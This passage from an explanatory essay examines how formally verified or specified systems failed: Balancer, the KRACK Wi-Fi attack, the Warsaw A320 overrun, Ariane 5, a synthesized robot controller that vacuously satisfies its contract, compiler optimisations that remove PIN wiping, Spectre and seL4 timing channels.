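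The lower figures subtract what people got back. CertiK's figure is about $96.4 million after freezes and returns. Balancer's post-mortem, as reported in AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, put the theft at $121.1 million and the amount "protected or recovered" at $45.7 million, a difference of $75.4 million. But $19.3 million of that $45.7 million was in newer pools that Balancer paused. If the attackers never had that money, only the other $26.4 million should be subtracted from the theft, which leaves $94.7 million. This is close to CertiK's figure, although CertiK's includes the copies. The attackers probably took between $113 million and $130 million and kept more than $90 million.

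Xeonus and 0xDanko's *Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks* proposed how to return about $8 million that outside rescuers and a joint operation with Certora had saved. StakeWise, which issues one of the stolen tokens, recovered another $19.7 million and handled it separately. The proposal notes that users understand the inherent risks of such exchanges, and Balancer's terms of use release it from liability. Depositors had therefore legally accepted some risk, but they may not have expected traders to be able to buy their tokens for almost nothing. One person who replied to the proposal wrote, "Give me back my money and I'm out of here." Balancer did not recover commercially either. Harrison (2026) reports in *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack* that the chief executive of Balancer Labs proposed a phased shutdown in September 2026.

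### The Wi-Fi handshake

The second case has no stolen millions, but it affected far more people. WPA2 is the part of the Wi-Fi standard that encrypts traffic between a device and an access point, such as a home router. When a device joins a network, the two exchange four messages, known as the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh encryption key. Both sides start with a shared secret, which can be the Wi-Fi password. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, set out the steps:

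1. The access point sends the device a fresh nonce, a number meant for one use only.
2. The device picks a nonce of its own and computes the session key from the shared secret and both nonces. It sends its nonce to the access point, along with a code that only someone with the session key could have computed.
3. The access point computes the same session key and checks the code. It then sends a second key, for broadcast traffic, in encrypted form.
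4. The device installs both keys, which means that it is ready to encrypt with them, and sends a confirmation. When the access point receives it, it installs the session key too.

Neither the password nor the session key is ever sent over the air. In 2005, He, Sundararajan and colleagues published a formal analysis of the handshake. They concluded that the session key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity, even when an attacker alters and replays messages. Cremers and colleagues call the published arguments proof sketches, but nobody seems to have found a mistake in them.

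Other researchers had proved that the encryption methods WPA2 uses are secure as long as the sender never uses the same packet number, which also serves as a nonce, twice with the same key. WPA2 meets this condition by starting the packet number at zero when a device installs a key and adding one with every packet.

The condition matters because of how the encryption works. The sender feeds the key and the packet number into a cipher, which produces a string of random-looking bits called the keystream. It then combines the keystream with the message using exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Suppose the message is 1010 and the keystream is 0110:

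1010 ⊕ 0110 = 1100

An eavesdropper sees only 1100. If the sender now uses the same key and packet number for the message 0011, the keystream is again 0110, and the eavesdropper sees 0011 ⊕ 0110 = 0101. Someone who knows or guesses the first message can recover the keystream and then the second message, without the key:

1100 ⊕ 1010 = 0110

0101 ⊕ 0110 = 0011

Guessing is often easy, because much network traffic has predictable content.

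### How the same key went in twice

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of the Belgian university KU Leuven showed how to make a device repeat its packet numbers, using what they called a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK. The attacker, who must be within radio range, sits between the device and the access point, passes on the first three messages and blocks the fourth. The device has already installed the session key and begins to send data, numbering its packets from zero. Because the access point has received no confirmation, it sends message 3 again, and the attacker lets this copy through. The device then reinstalls the key and resets the packet number to zero, so its next packets reuse keystream.

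This lets the attacker decrypt and replay traffic. The attacker can also forge messages in one direction with one of WPA2's three encryption methods, and in both directions with another. Ordinary radio noise may also trigger the flaw, without an attacker, by destroying the fourth message.

The attacker never learns the session key or impersonates either side in the handshake, so both properties proved in 2005 remain true. The cryptographer Matthew Green concluded in *Falling through the KRACKs* that people had closely studied the handshake and the encryption separately, but that apparently nobody had studied them together. The proof of the encryption assumed that no packet number repeats under one key. In Jackson and Zave's terms, this was an assumption about the encryption's environment, which included the handshake, but the proof of the handshake did not establish it.

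Devices were vulnerable because they followed the standard. In its diagram of the client's behaviour, a device that receives message 3 again returns to the step that leads to installing the keys. According to a reply in the comments on Green's post, Windows and iOS rejected the improper installation message. Some Linux and Android devices had a separate flaw that the standard did not require. They installed an all-zero key, which made them much easier to attack.

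Users of a protocol called "Wi-Fi Protected Access" almost certainly expected it to keep their traffic private. Specialists had also come to trust it. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) lists the reasons the handshake had appeared secure: more than a decade without an attack other than password guessing, a proof for the key and a proof for the encryption. Nobody knows whether criminals ever used the attack. The documented harm is that anyone nearby with the right tools could read traffic people believed to be private, unless a website or app added its own encryption.

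### Was the property missing, or the behaviour?

*Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by the formal verification company Galois, defends the original proofs. It argues that the researchers deliberately left out the behaviour that KRACK exploits, and that every proof covers one well-defined part of a larger whole. It warns against announcing "we have proved this protocol secure" when the theorem is narrower. But a user has no way to tell a deliberate omission from an accidental one.

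Galois also says that the models behind the earlier proofs matched the standard, as far as anyone knew in 2017. Cremers and colleagues disagree. They identify three simplifications in the 2005 analysis, any one of which was enough to hide KRACK. The analysis did not explicitly consider the properties of the encryption. It tracked only one of the protocol's counters and assumed that this counter always increases, which isn't true of devices that follow the standard. It also modeled each handshake as a single pass from the first message to the last, leaving out the repeated messages that reset the counters.

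In both cases, a useful repair had to both add the missing property to the specification and include in the model the behaviour that could violate it. Suppose the 2005 Wi-Fi proof had also required that a device never install the same key twice. In a straight-line model, message 3 arrives only once, so the requirement would have held trivially and the proof would still have succeeded. The Balancer proofs may have had the same weakness, if their simplified arithmetic did not round.

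### The Tamarin analyses

In 2020, two groups re-analyzed WPA2 with Tamarin, a program that searches for either a proof that a protocol has a property or a sequence of steps that violates it. Tamarin assumes an attacker who controls the whole network. Singh, Moreira and colleagues found that KRACK violates none of the security properties that the Wi-Fi standard requires of the handshake, so those properties were insufficient.

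Cremers and colleagues wanted to know whether the fixes work, and there was good reason to doubt it. Vanhoef and Piessens had proposed countermeasures in 2017 with only an informal argument that they would work, and the IEEE, the standards body, had adopted a slightly different countermeasure. In 2018 the two researchers published new variants of the attack that bypassed both. They remarked that preventing key reinstallations was "harder than expected" and called for formal models of the standard.

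The new model includes the repeated messages, the counters, the separate handshake for broadcast keys and a power-saving mode in which a device sleeps and collects the current broadcast key when it wakes. Protocol models of this kind traditionally treat encryption as perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing. Cremers and colleagues added an exception in which an attacker who obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and nonce gets the key.

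Real nonce reuse rarely reveals that much, but the exaggeration errs on the safe side and changes what the old property means. "The session key stays secret" was true in the 2005 sense even during a KRACK attack. Under the new rule, it becomes false as soon as a device repeats a packet number in two different messages, so a proof of secrecy must also rule out harmful repetition. The specification's wording barely changes, and the stronger guarantee comes from a more pessimistic model of the attacker.

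Without countermeasures, the model is vulnerable to the KRACK attacks. With two of the countermeasures that Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested, Tamarin proves that the keys stay secret and that the two sides authenticate each other. These countermeasures require a device not to reset the nonce of a key it has already installed, and to delete the current broadcast key before it goes to sleep. The analysis took around 70 lemmas, nearly all of which Tamarin proved automatically, in about two hours on an eight-core machine.

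The proofs cover the protocol's design, not the code in any particular device. Cremers and colleagues cite Kr00k, a flaw that made some Wi-Fi chips keep transmitting data after a device had disconnected. The standard did not require this behavior, so the flaw does not contradict their results.

### Repair, and when it comes

These two histories are arguably good news, because once people knew what was missing, they could write it down and prove it. The repaired specifications also exclude far more than the attacks that prompted them. The round-trip property rules out any profit from a swap and its reverse, whether or not the profit comes from rounding. The nonce rule in the Tamarin model covers every route to nonce reuse in the model, including those nobody has tried. Informal patching did less well, since the first two fixes for KRACK failed within a year.

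Each repair came after the damage. Twelve years passed between the 2005 analysis of WPA2 and the discovery of KRACK, and three more before anyone had a formal argument that the fixes were sufficient. Balancer v2 ran for three years with a rounding error, and nothing in its proofs indicated that a property was missing.

But the dates do not quite fit this reading. A researcher discovered KRACK after rereading code and wondering what would happen if a function ran twice, and manufacturers heard about it months before the public did. Balancer's third version, v3, had already repaired the design and was safe from the 2025 attack. According to Certora's *Balancer V3* (2024), the firm reviewed v3 in August and September 2024, more than a year before the attack. The developers of v3 had set explicit rounding directions for every calculation, and Certora had at some point proved that swapping back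 and forth never makes a profit, though only for a simplified pool.

The hazards were already known in both cases. Cryptographers knew that repeating a nonce was dangerous, and had made avoiding it a condition of their proofs. Trail of Bits had reported the rounding flaw four years before the theft, and a rounding error had let attackers empty Hundred Finance, a lending service, in 2023. But people lacked a reason to think these hazards belonged in the specification of the particular system. They usually got that reason from an attack, on them or on somebody else. Learning this way is tolerable when a first failure is survivable, and whether it would be with AI is one of the points in dispute over provable safety.

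Better specifications also do not fix systems already in use. Balancer could pause its version 5 pools only for a limited period, which had ended before the attack, so its engineers could not switch them off. Certora identified the cause less than three hours after the first theft. Wi-Fi devices could at least receive updates, but only if their makers issued them and their owners installed them.

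Neither repaired specification is complete. Certora says that the swap rule for v3 does not exclude every exploit. Cremers and colleagues did not settle whether an attacker can still make a device reinstall an old broadcast key, and the properties they proved would hold even if an attacker could. Reinstalling the key would let the attacker replay broadcast messages to the device.

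## False assumptions about the surroundings: the Warsaw landing and Ariane 5

Balancer and WPA2 failed because nobody had specified a property that users needed. A system can also meet a reasonable specification and fail because its surroundings differ from what the designers assumed. In Jackson and Zave's scheme, this means that the domain assumption D is false. Two accidents in the 1990s happened this way: an airliner ran off a runway in Warsaw, and the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in flight. Nobody had formally proved either system correct, but a proof would have relied on the same false assumptions.

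### The A320's braking conditions

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, landed in Warsaw in a thunderstorm, overran the runway and hit an earth bank. Two of the 70 people on board died. Regulators had issued the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness in April 1990.

An A320 has three main ways to slow down on a runway. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight onto its wheels. Thrust reversers direct the engines' exhaust forwards. The third is the wheel brakes. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) lists the conditions under which each device worked once the pilots had selected it:

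- **Ground spoilers:** both main landing gear legs carry a load, or the wheels on both legs turn faster than 72 knots.
- **Thrust reversers:** both main landing gear legs carry a load.
- **Wheel brakes:** the wheels on both legs turn faster than 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer works out.

A leg counted as loaded when its shock absorber was compressed, which took at least 6.3 tonnes. (Elsewhere the investigators give 72 knots as the threshold for the wheel brakes too.)

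The conditions on the spoilers and reversers are there to prevent them from opening in flight. Spoilers that opened in the air would remove the lift that keeps the aircraft up. American regulators require manufacturers to show that a reverser could open and close safely in flight, even if pilots should only use it on the ground.

The requirement is therefore that the devices must stay shut in the air and must open on the ground when the pilots want them. The computer can't directly observe whether the aircraft is on the ground, so the specification refers to load and wheel speed instead. The spoiler specification depends on a domain assumption, roughly that an aircraft that has just landed either has a load on both main legs or has both sets of wheels turning faster than 72 knots. In Warsaw, this assumption was false for nine seconds.

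### Nine seconds on the runway

A weather front was crossing the airport. An earlier flight had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and the tower warned the crew about it. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add up to 20 knots to their approach speed in such conditions, and the crew flew faster than normal. The tower also reported a light wind from the front and side, but at touchdown the plane had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10 knots.

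At a height of 50 feet, the airspeed was 159 knots, 29 above the recommended 130. The pilot banked to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right leg touched the runway first. The flight recorder shows what followed:

| Seconds after first contact | Metres from start of runway | Ground speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | 170 | Right main gear touches down |
| 3 | 1,028 | 164 | Nose gear touches down |
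| 4 | 1,113 | 164 | Pilots select full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 | 154 | Left main gear touches down |
| 11 | 1,680 | 148 | Spoilers are fully open |
| 12 | 1,756 | 144 | Reversers start to move |
| 13 | 1,830 | 136 | Wheel brakes begin to work (approximate time) |
| 14 | 1,900 | 132 | Reversers reach full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | 72 | Aircraft leaves the runway |
| 34 | 2,890 | 58 | Aircraft hits the earth bank |

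During the first nine seconds, the aircraft used 755 metres of runway with no working brakes. The left leg was off the ground, so the load condition was false. The wheel-speed condition was also false, because the left wheels weren't rolling and the right ones were probably aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water). The computer kept the spoilers and reversers shut, as its specification required.

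The aircraft was banked to the right, and it was also too light on its wheels to compress both shock absorbers, which takes 2 × 6.3 = 12.6 tonnes. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimates that at 152 knots the wings were still carrying 51.5 tonnes of an aircraft that weighed about 58.8 tonnes, which left only 7.3 tonnes on the wheels. The pilot therefore could not have compressed both shock absorbers at that speed, however he placed the wheels. Leyman calculates that even a landing with level wings would have delayed the brakes by about four seconds, until the aircraft had slowed to roughly 143 knots. The spoilers would have put more weight on the wheels, but they could not open until enough weight was already there.

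The crew could not override the lock. The pilot tried the wheel brakes immediately after first contact and asked his colleague for help when they did not work.

According to the pilots' operating manual, armed spoilers extend "at MLG touch down" (MLG is the main landing gear) once the thrust levers are at idle. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin treats the manual as a specification and observes that such descriptions can confuse a fact about the world with the value a sensor gives for it. He suggests using separate variables for touchdown and "sensed" touchdown. A pilot who read the manual's sentence literally would have expected spoilers when the wheels met the runway, but the computer needed 6.3 tonnes on each leg or two sets of fast-turning wheels before extending them.

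Requiring more evidence before the computer treats the aircraft as landed makes the spoilers less likely to open in flight but more likely to stay shut on a runway. Airbus chose different conditions for its A330 and A340, where, according to Leyman, having one main leg and the nose gear on the ground was enough. In Warsaw, both were on the ground after three seconds.

### How much the braking logic explains

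The official investigators attributed the accident to the crew's incorrect decisions after the windshear warning. They added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of its brakes, and that the manual contained too little information about how extra speed increases landing distance.

Höhl and Ladkin (1997) object that this leaves out causes the investigators had recorded. They went through the official report and checked, for each pair of events, whether one was a necessary cause of the other. *An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, a later treatment of the same accident, sets out the test, under which A is a necessary causal factor in B if B would not have happened without A and with everything else unchanged.

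By this test, the official statement of causes omits the earth bank and the runway's surface. The airport authority had built the bank for radio equipment, 90 metres beyond the runway. The collision with it killed one pilot and started the fire whose smoke killed a passenger. Höhl and Ladkin argue that without the bank, the overrun could have been "unfortunate but not deadly". On a different runway surface, the wheel brakes might have worked earlier. The Polish authorities controlled both the bank and the surface, and were also responsible for the report. Höhl and Ladkin note this but draw no conclusion from it. They also think that the many commentators who took the braking logic for the main cause were probably wrong.

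Leyman, who had past connections with Airbus, put numbers on the competing explanations, partly by estimating figures that the official report didn't give. By his calculation, the aircraft needed 3,160 metres from the start of the runway to stop, and it had 2,800. If the spoilers and brakes had worked without delay and nothing else had changed, it would have stopped after 2,745 metres. That is only 55 metres from the end, which is too close to be sure of given the guesswork involved. (In his discussion, Leyman gives 2,510 metres for this change, but his own table shows that this figure also assumes no aquaplaning.)

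Other changes would also have prevented the overrun. If the speed and tailwind had been at Lufthansa's limits and the wings level, both shock absorbers would have compressed at once, and the aircraft would have stopped after 2,225 metres. Without aquaplaning, the wheels would have spun up and allowed the spoilers and brakes to work, and the aircraft would have needed about 2,350 metres to stop. Leyman concludes that it is not useful to single out one cause.

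This seems right for the accident as a whole. The false assumption explains why the devices stayed shut for nine seconds, and the speed, the tailwind, the water, the worn tyres and the earth bank explain why nine seconds mattered so much. But the speed and the water also made the assumption false, so the crew's decisions and the design of the logic are not really rival explanations.

Leyman's figures also show how narrow the assumption was. He estimates that the logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's own manual let pilots add 15 knots, which left a margin of 8, but Lufthansa's let them add 20, which left a margin of 3 in gusty weather. Airbus and Lufthansa had in effect written down different versions of D, and the pilots were following Lufthansa's less cautious version before the wind took their speed above both allowances.

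### Software from Ariane 4

The assumption in Warsaw failed in unusual weather, but the one in the software of Ariane 5, a European rocket, was certain to fail on a normal flight because it was based on a different rocket. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. Neither the weather nor a mechanical fault contributed.

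The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures how a rocket is pointing and moving. The rocket carried two of these units, one active and one backup, with identical hardware and software. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

Part of the software aligns the unit before launch by finding north and the direction of gravity while the rocket stands still. The alignment results are meaningless after liftoff. On earlier Arianes, engineers let the alignment run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, in case someone stopped the countdown in its last few seconds. Otherwise, restarting the countdown would have required a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more, and the launch might have missed its window. The feature was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence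 and did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

The alignment software calculated BH (horizontal bias), which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The developers knew that such conversions could fail and had identified seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including BH, to keep the computer's workload within its limit of 80% of capacity. They reasoned that each of the three had either a physical limit or a large margin of safety.

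Jézéquel and Meyer point out in *Put it in the contract* that this analysis was correct for Ariane 4's flight path. But Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, BH became too large for 16 bits and the conversion failed. The alignment would have switched off about ten seconds later.

The backup unit failed first, and the active one failed a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the rocket's main computer, which treated it as flight data. To correct a deviation that had not happened, the main computer swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore it apart.

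### Whether Ariane 5 behaved "to specification"

Ariane 5's inertial units met their specification, at least in the step that made the loss inevitable. The specification required each unit to respond to any exception (an error that interrupts a program) by reporting the failure, storing the details and shutting down its processor, and both units did. The Inquiry Board wrote that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it".

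It is less clear whether the failed conversion violated the specification. The Board attributes the loss to "specification and design errors", and it calls the unprotected conversion a design error. But the project partners had agreed not to include Ariane 5's flight path in the units' requirements and specification. Nobody has pointed to a sentence in the specification that the conversion violated, and a specification that doesn't mention the flight path could hardly contain one. So the units probably conformed to their specification throughout. This conclusion doesn't extend to the rocket as a whole, because the Board does not discuss what the main computer's specification required it to do with diagnostic data.

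Ariane 5 is a weaker case than the A320 in one respect, since no independent authority had certified the units. The project had "qualified" them, mainly through tests, but nobody tried them on a simulated Ariane 5 flight, mostly because the specification did not include the flight path. Simulations of the complete flight used software stand-ins for the two units. After the accident, engineers fed the actual flight path into a simulation of the units' software, and the simulation reproduced the failure.

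Ariane 5's shutdown rule closely parallels the A320's lock on its spoilers. Ariane's engineers expected hardware to fail at random, and for a random fault it makes sense to shut down the broken unit and switch to the healthy one. This assumes that the two units will not fail together. But both ran the same software, so a software error triggered the safeguard against random hardware faults in both units and switched them off, although their hardware was healthy. The Board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best estimate.

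People have drawn very different lessons from the report. Nuseibeh collected the interpretations he had heard, starting with the programmers' view that the failure was clearly a programming error. Jézéquel and Meyer think the developers lacked the right design technique. As their title suggests, that technique is to write such assumptions into a contract kept with the code. Ladkin (1998) considers their argument fundamentally mistaken but reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument.

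A formal proof might not have saved the rocket, because proving that the conversion never overflows would have required assuming a limit on BH that was true for Ariane 4 but false for Ariane 5. The proof would have helped by requiring someone to write that limit down. As it was, the source code included no justification for leaving BH unprotected, and the Board found that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. If the documents had included the line "BH stays below 32,768", Ariane 5's engineers could have checked it against their own flight path. The Board similarly recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the code about the values it receives, and including the flight path in specifications and tests.

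### Controllers that make their own assumptions false

Writing the assumption into the formal specification creates a new problem if software designs the controller. In reactive synthesis, a program takes a specification and automatically builds a controller that is guaranteed to satisfy it. The specification often has the form of a contract with an assumption A about the environment and a guarantee G about the system. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) gives the usual definition: a contract is realisable if the system has a strategy that ensures G whenever the environment satisfies A. This is the same as being able to ensure

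A ⇒ G

In logic, this implication is false only when A is true and G is false, so a controller can satisfy the specification either by making G true or by making A false.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, illustrate this with two robots in a small maze of six cells:

| 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |

Walls separate cell 1 from cell 4 and cell 3 from cell 6, so the only way between the rows is through cells 2 and 5. The synthesis tool generates the controller for one robot, Red, and treats the other, Blue, as part of the environment. In each round, Blue takes its turn before Red, and each may stay put or move one step into an empty cell. Blue starts in cell 4 and Red in cell 6.

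- **A:** Blue visits cells 3 and 4 again and again, forever.
- **G:** Red visits cells 1 and 6 again and again, forever.

Red can't achieve G without some assumption, because Blue could park in cell 5 and block the passage. A rules this out, since Blue has to keep moving between the rows to reach its own goals. The designer wants the robots to take turns, for example like this:

| Round | Blue | Red |
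|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 |

After eight rounds, both robots have visited both of their goals and are back where they started, so they can repeat the cycle forever. A and G are both true.

When Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to slugs, an existing synthesis tool, it produced a different controller, in which Red waits until Blue has moved to the upper row, then goes to cell 4 and stays there forever. Blue can never return to cell 4, so A is false. Red never reaches cell 1, so G is false too. A ⇒ G is still true, so the controller is formally correct. If Blue delays at the start, Red parks in cell 5 instead, with the same result.

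The controller satisfies its specification vacuously, like the sorting function that returns an empty list, but it does so by making the assumption false through its own actions. In Warsaw and on Ariane 5, the surroundings made the assumption false. These robots exist only in a test problem, but Majumdar and colleagues write that synthesis tools regularly produce such controllers.

### Keeping the assumption achievable

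Several obvious repairs don't work in the maze. Removing the assumption would require Red to reach its goals even if Blue never moved, which is impossible. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) includes removing assumptions among its ways of changing a specification. Replacing the implication with a requirement that both A and G hold also fails, because Red cannot force Blue to visit cell 3.

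*LTLf Synthesis Under Environment Specifications for Reachability and Safety Properties* (2023) instead treats an assumption as a set of strategies with which the environment can make it true whatever the agent does, so a controller can't make such an assumption false. But Blue has no such strategy, because it has to leave the lower row to reach cell 3, and Red can then block its way back. When two agents share a space, each usually depends on some restraint from the other.

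Majumdar and colleagues keep the implication and add a second condition, which they call non-conflictingness. At every point that can arise while Red follows its strategy, Blue must still have some way to continue that satisfies A. The eight-round cycle always meets this condition. The strategy from slugs fails it when Red settles in cell 4, so the new method rejects that strategy. If Blue does what A describes whenever Red leaves that possible, the two conditions together ensure both A and G.

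The second condition can't go into G as an extra clause, because G describes a single run of the system, and one run does not show what else could have happened. If Blue never reaches cell 3 in some run, Red may have blocked it, or Blue may have had a clear path and stayed where it was. The record of positions could be the same in both cases, so the algorithm has to examine all the ways the run could have continued to tell them apart.

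The method works for GR(1), a restricted class of specifications made up of rules that must always hold and goals that must recur forever. Engineers use this class because synthesis for it is relatively fast. In the worst case, the number of symbolic steps grows with the square of the number of states for both the new algorithm and the ordinary one.

The new algorithm was slower. Majumdar and colleagues tried both algorithms on the original maze and four larger ones, and the ordinary one produced a blocking controller every time. For a maze of 3 columns and 20 rows, the ordinary algorithm took 21 seconds and produced a controller with 64 states. The new algorithm took 201 seconds, and its controller had 5,799 states because a controller that takes turns must handle far more situations than one that parks. When the researchers changed the rules so that Blue could jump over Red, blocking became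 impossible, and the ordinary algorithm also produced controllers that reached their goals. The ordinary algorithm had therefore worked correctly, and the fault was that the specification allowed blocking.

If one team designs both robots, it can also give each its own contract. *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (2023) presents an algorithm that finds compatible contracts whenever the two agents can reach their goals by cooperating. Blue must then keep a guarantee while pursuing its goals.

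Non-conflictingness prevents only one way for an assumption to fail. It would not have helped in Warsaw or on Ariane 5, where the controller did not cause the assumption to fail. It also ensures only that Blue has some way to reach its goals, and Blue may not be able to use it. Majumdar and colleagues describe a robot that has to recharge its battery in the lower left corner before it can go on to the upper right. In round 2 of the cycle, Red moves into cell 5 while Blue is in cell 2. According to the model, Blue can still go on to cell 3, so the condition holds. But if Blue's battery is low, it has to return to cell 4 first, and Red is in the way. The remedy therefore also depends on a domain assumption, that the other agent can take any route the model allows.

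## Behaviour the formal model leaves out: timing, erased secrets and split packets

Ariane 5's engineers could have written down that BH stays below 32,768, and the researchers who analysed WPA2 could have required that a device never install the same key twice. Their models already had the terms needed to state these conditions, but some missing conditions can't be stated in the model at all. In a model without a clock, for example, nobody can state that a program's running time must not depend on a password, so a proof can be valid even if the running time reveals the password. Compilers, processors and the remote-login protocol SSH have all had gaps of this kind.

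### The compiler and the wiped PIN

Most compilers also optimise, which means that they rewrite a program to make it faster. An optimisation is correct if the rewritten program gives the same visible results as the original. D'Silva, Payer and Song, in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (2015), show how a correct optimisation can undo a security measure. Here is a short C function in the style of their examples:

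```
int check_pin(void) {
    int pin = read_pin();
    int ok = (pin == stored_pin);
    pin = 0;
    return ok;
}
```

The line `pin = 0` has no effect on the result. The programmer added it to erase the PIN from memory, where an attacker might find it through a bug elsewhere in the program. Compilers treat this line as a dead store, an assignment whose value is never read. Deleting dead stores is a standard optimisation, and the widely used compiler GCC does it by default when optimisation is on.

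Suppose a user types the correct PIN, 4921, and the program keeps it in memory:

| | As written | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Value returned | 1 | 1 |
| Value left in memory | 0 | 4921 |

A proof that the optimisation is correct compares only the first row. D'Silva and colleagues describe such proofs as a game in which an analyst picks a run of the optimised program and the compiler writer has to find a run of the original that looks the same to the analyst. The compiler writer always wins if the analyst can see only what goes into a function and what comes out. But an analyst who can also see leftover memory wins by picking the run that leaves 4921 behind, because the original program always leaves 0.

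Adding a clause to the specification would not help. In the model of C that these proofs use, a function's local variables cease to exist when the function returns. Both versions would therefore trivially satisfy the requirement "no copy of the PIN remains afterwards", and the proof would still succeed.

The argument covers formally verified compilers. D'Silva and colleagues assume that the compiler has no bugs, and they cite the work on CompCert, the verified C compiler, among the proofs that deleting dead stores is correct. However, they argue from the structure of the proofs, not from a leak in a program that CompCert compiled.

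Compilers can also expose secrets through timing. Programmers who write encryption code often give both branches of a decision the same amount of arithmetic, so that the running time doesn't reveal which branch ran. In one of the paper's examples, each branch does three multiplications, but one branch does the same multiplication three times. The compiler does it once and multiplies the result by three, so that branch needs only two multiplications. Someone who can time the function may then learn whether the secret input begins with a particular value.

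The programmers' expectation is unusually clear, since the line that wipes the PIN has no other purpose. Compiler developers answer that they promised only what the language standard requires. *Silent Bugs Matter* (2023), by Xu, Lu and colleagues, describes the same disagreement, in which compiler developers expect users to understand every assumption in the language specification, while users may wrongly assume that their code is secure.

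To stop the compiler from deleting wiping code, a C programmer can mark a variable as "volatile", which tells the compiler not to remove reads and writes of it. Microsoft also supplies a function for wiping memory. D'Silva and colleagues argue that programmers often misuse "volatile", that compilers sometimes translate it wrongly, and that it doesn't help with many of the other optimisations. A public catalogue of software weaknesses lists deleted wiping code as a known problem, but their paper does not describe a theft resulting from it.

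### Spectre

Processors have a specification too, called the instruction-set architecture. It defines what each instruction does to the processor's registers and to memory, but not how long it takes. Leaving out timing lets manufacturers make faster chips that still run old programs.

Much of a processor's speed comes from parts that the instruction set barely describes. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. A branch predictor guesses which way a program will go at its next decision, so that the processor can work ahead. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results. Both parts affect how long a program takes without changing what it computes.

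*Spectre Attacks* (2018) showed how to steal data this way. Suppose a program contains the following line, and the list A has ten entries:

```
if (x < 10) y = B[A[x]];
```

1. The attacker runs the line many times with values of x below 10, so the branch predictor learns to expect that the condition is true.
2. The attacker then supplies a much larger x, chosen so that "A[x]" is a secret byte elsewhere in memory. Say the byte is 83.
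3. The processor guesses that x is below 10 and works ahead. It reads the 83 and fetches entry 83 of B, which leaves a copy in the cache.
4. The processor finds that x is not below 10 and discards both values. The registers and memory are now exactly as the instruction set requires.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each entry of B. Entry 83 is faster than the rest because it is still in the cache, so the secret byte is 83.

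A real attack spaces out the entries of B, because a cache fetches neighbouring data together. The researchers wrote a victim program with secrets in its memory and read all of it. They also mounted the attack in JavaScript, the language of web pages, and got past the barrier that browsers put around code from websites.

Nobody had formally proved these chips correct, but such a proof would not have ruled out Spectre, because the attack works even when the chip computes everything correctly. Heiser (2018) concluded in *Stop the leaks* that the instruction set "abstracts too much for security". Heiser helped develop seL4, a verified kernel whose proofs have the same gap.

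### A kernel proof without a clock

seL4's proof of confidentiality compares two runs of the whole system. Call the program that holds a secret High, and the program that must not learn it Low. The two runs start out identical except for High's secret. If Low can't tell them apart, no information has reached it.

Whether Low can tell two runs apart depends on what the model includes. If High's secret bit is 1, say High reads a large amount of data, and if it is 0, High does nothing. Low then reads a number of its own, such as 7. In a model that leaves out timing, Low gets 7 in both runs, so the runs look identical. On a real chip, High's data may have pushed Low's number out of the cache, so reading it takes perhaps 200 clock cycles instead of 5. Low can use the difference to work out the secret bit.

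*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser, Klein and Murray, 2019) says that the approach to verifying seL4 "has no concept of time". The proof rules out storage channels, in which one program leaves information in part of the system's state that another can read, but it does not cover timing channels like the one in the example.

Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) measured such a channel on seL4 in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*. One program signalled a 1 by making a particular request to the kernel and a 0 by doing nothing. A second program timed the same request. When both programs used the same copy of the kernel, the channel had a capacity of 9.6 thousandths of a bit, which is small but well above the about 0.1 thousandths that sampling error alone would produce.

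seL4's developers openly acknowledge this limit. Their proof assumes that the hardware model captures every relevant information channel, and their list of assumptions adds, "We know this not to be the case." A customer who has heard only that seL4 provably keeps secrets could still expect the proof to cover timing, so the problem lies as much in how people understand the theorem as in what it omits about the hardware.

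### SSH packets in pieces

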